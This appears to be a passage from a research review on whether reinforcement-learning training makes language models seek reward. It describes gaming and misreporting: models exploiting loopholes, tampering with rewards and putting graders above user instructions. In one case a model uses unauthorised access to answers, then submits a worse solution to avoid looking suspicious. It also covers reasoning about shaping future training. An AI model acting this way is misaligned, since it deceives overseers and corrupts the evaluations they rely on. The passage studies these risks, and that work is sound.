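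The model in this experiment could learn to give itself full marks without representing reward. REINFORCE makes a model that happens to give itself full marks do so more often, and it reinforces a poor summary followed by full marks as strongly as a good one. An agent that wanted reward would also learn to give itself full marks, so the result is compatible with both Turner's account of training and the ideal maximiser's reasoning. An experimenter could distinguish between them by freezing the model's weights, convincing it that low grades now earn the reward, and seeing whether the grades it gives itself fall.

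*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games, one of which involved self-evaluation and another reward tampering. Like the results from the agents that stood under the bucket in the tomato garden, these results show that models will learn exploits they can reach during training, but not what they would do with an exploit that training never rewarded.

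### Reasoning traces and internal states

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and some mention their graders without prompting. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of o3 transcripts on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. One model added irrelevant text-processing code because a hidden grading script checked for it. Another stated that graders took priority over the user's instructions. The experimenters picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

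A trace can also show a more complicated motive than wanting a high score. In a case that Anthropic documented, a preview version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score on that test would have submitted the perfect answer. This model was evidently concerned with how someone else might later judge its work, and the broad definition of reward-seeking also covers that concern.

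A model's reasoning traces are poor evidence about its ultimate motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. This reasoning had so many levels that it would support nearly any interpretation, including that the model valued reward for its own sake or that it did not. A model can also act on a belief about its grader that it never writes down.

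Researchers can look for such beliefs in a model's internal activity. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could use the model's internal activity to distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from those that were hard, and this distinction grew sharper during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

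The suppression experiment is the best evidence so far for anyone who thinks that caring is an inner state with a certain role. It identifies a state inside the model that refers to the grader and shows by intervention that this state affects the model's behaviour. But a representation can affect behaviour without representing something the model wants. A model that wanted only to solve its user's problem might still think about the grader to work out what an ambiguous task requires, and it too would score worse without that information.

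### Reasoning about future training

Turner imagined a robot that refuses to press its own reward button because doing so would make it care less about rubbish. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed similar reasoning in transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In settings that did not mention training, the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

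Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It fits the view that a rational agent judges its options, including changes to itself, by its current goals. A model that valued only the reward for the current episode would have no reason to care which of its tendencies the reward strengthened. At least in these passages, GLM-5.3 treats reward as something that will change it rather than as its goal.

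GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that its developers would presumably approve of. The same reasoning could protect bad goals, because a schemer has to anticipate how training will change it before it can behave well to avoid that change. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, training a model to pay attention to its reward may also teach it how to stop that reward from changing it. However, the evidence is occasional passages of reasoning, and no experiment has yet shown how much they influence what GLM-5.3 does.

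### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader is a strategy that scores well in almost any task. *Physics of RL* makes this argument precise with a small mathematical model. Suppose a system reasons about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts at a task. It earns S on average in those attempts and L in the others, where L reflects its ordinary skill at that task. Its expected reward is

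J = p · S + (1 − p) · L

Training adjusts the system in whatever direction raises J. If we measure p by its log-odds, the push towards reward-seeking is

p · (1 − p) · (S − L)

Reward-seeking therefore spreads only if it earns more reward than ordinary skill does, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. Training also improves ordinary skill. If ordinary skill comes to earn as much reward as reward-seeking early on, training stops favouring reward-seeking, and it stays rare.

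For example, if p is 0.01, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4, the push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. If we also measure L by its log-odds, the push on ordinary skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. With only one task to practise, the system will mostly get better at that task.

If developers spread the same amount of training over 120 tasks, what the system learns about pleasing graders helps with all of them, while each ordinary skill helps with only one. Each skill gets a 120th of the practice, so training at first reinforces reward-seeking and each skill equally strongly. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, this balance requires ten times as many tasks. *Physics of RL* finds a broadly similar trade-off in its simulations, where enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

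*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) offers a more general theory. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more or less common, and checks it against training runs of language models. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

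The starting rate matters because the push is proportional to p when p is small, so a trait that starts out more common increases faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as the rich getting richer. This quantifies the argument that made Turner revise his forecast. An agent that has never encountered the idea of reward starts with p at zero and stays there, while a language model that has read about reward-seeking AI systems starts somewhat higher.

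Training on varied tasks favours whatever carries over between them, which includes arithmetic and a sincere wish to do what the user asks as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that wish only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or where thinking about the grader helps the system find out what to do. Developers can reduce S − L, and with it the push towards reward-seeking, by removing errors from their graders.

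The theory strengthens Christiano and Cohen's case for expecting training to select reward-seekers, and it weakens Turner's forecast for systems trained on many kinds of task. It can't settle what such a system ultimately values, because S depends only on how well the system's attempts score. If two systems score equally well, one that studies its grader to protect some other goal will spread just as fast as one that wants the grader's approval for its own sake.
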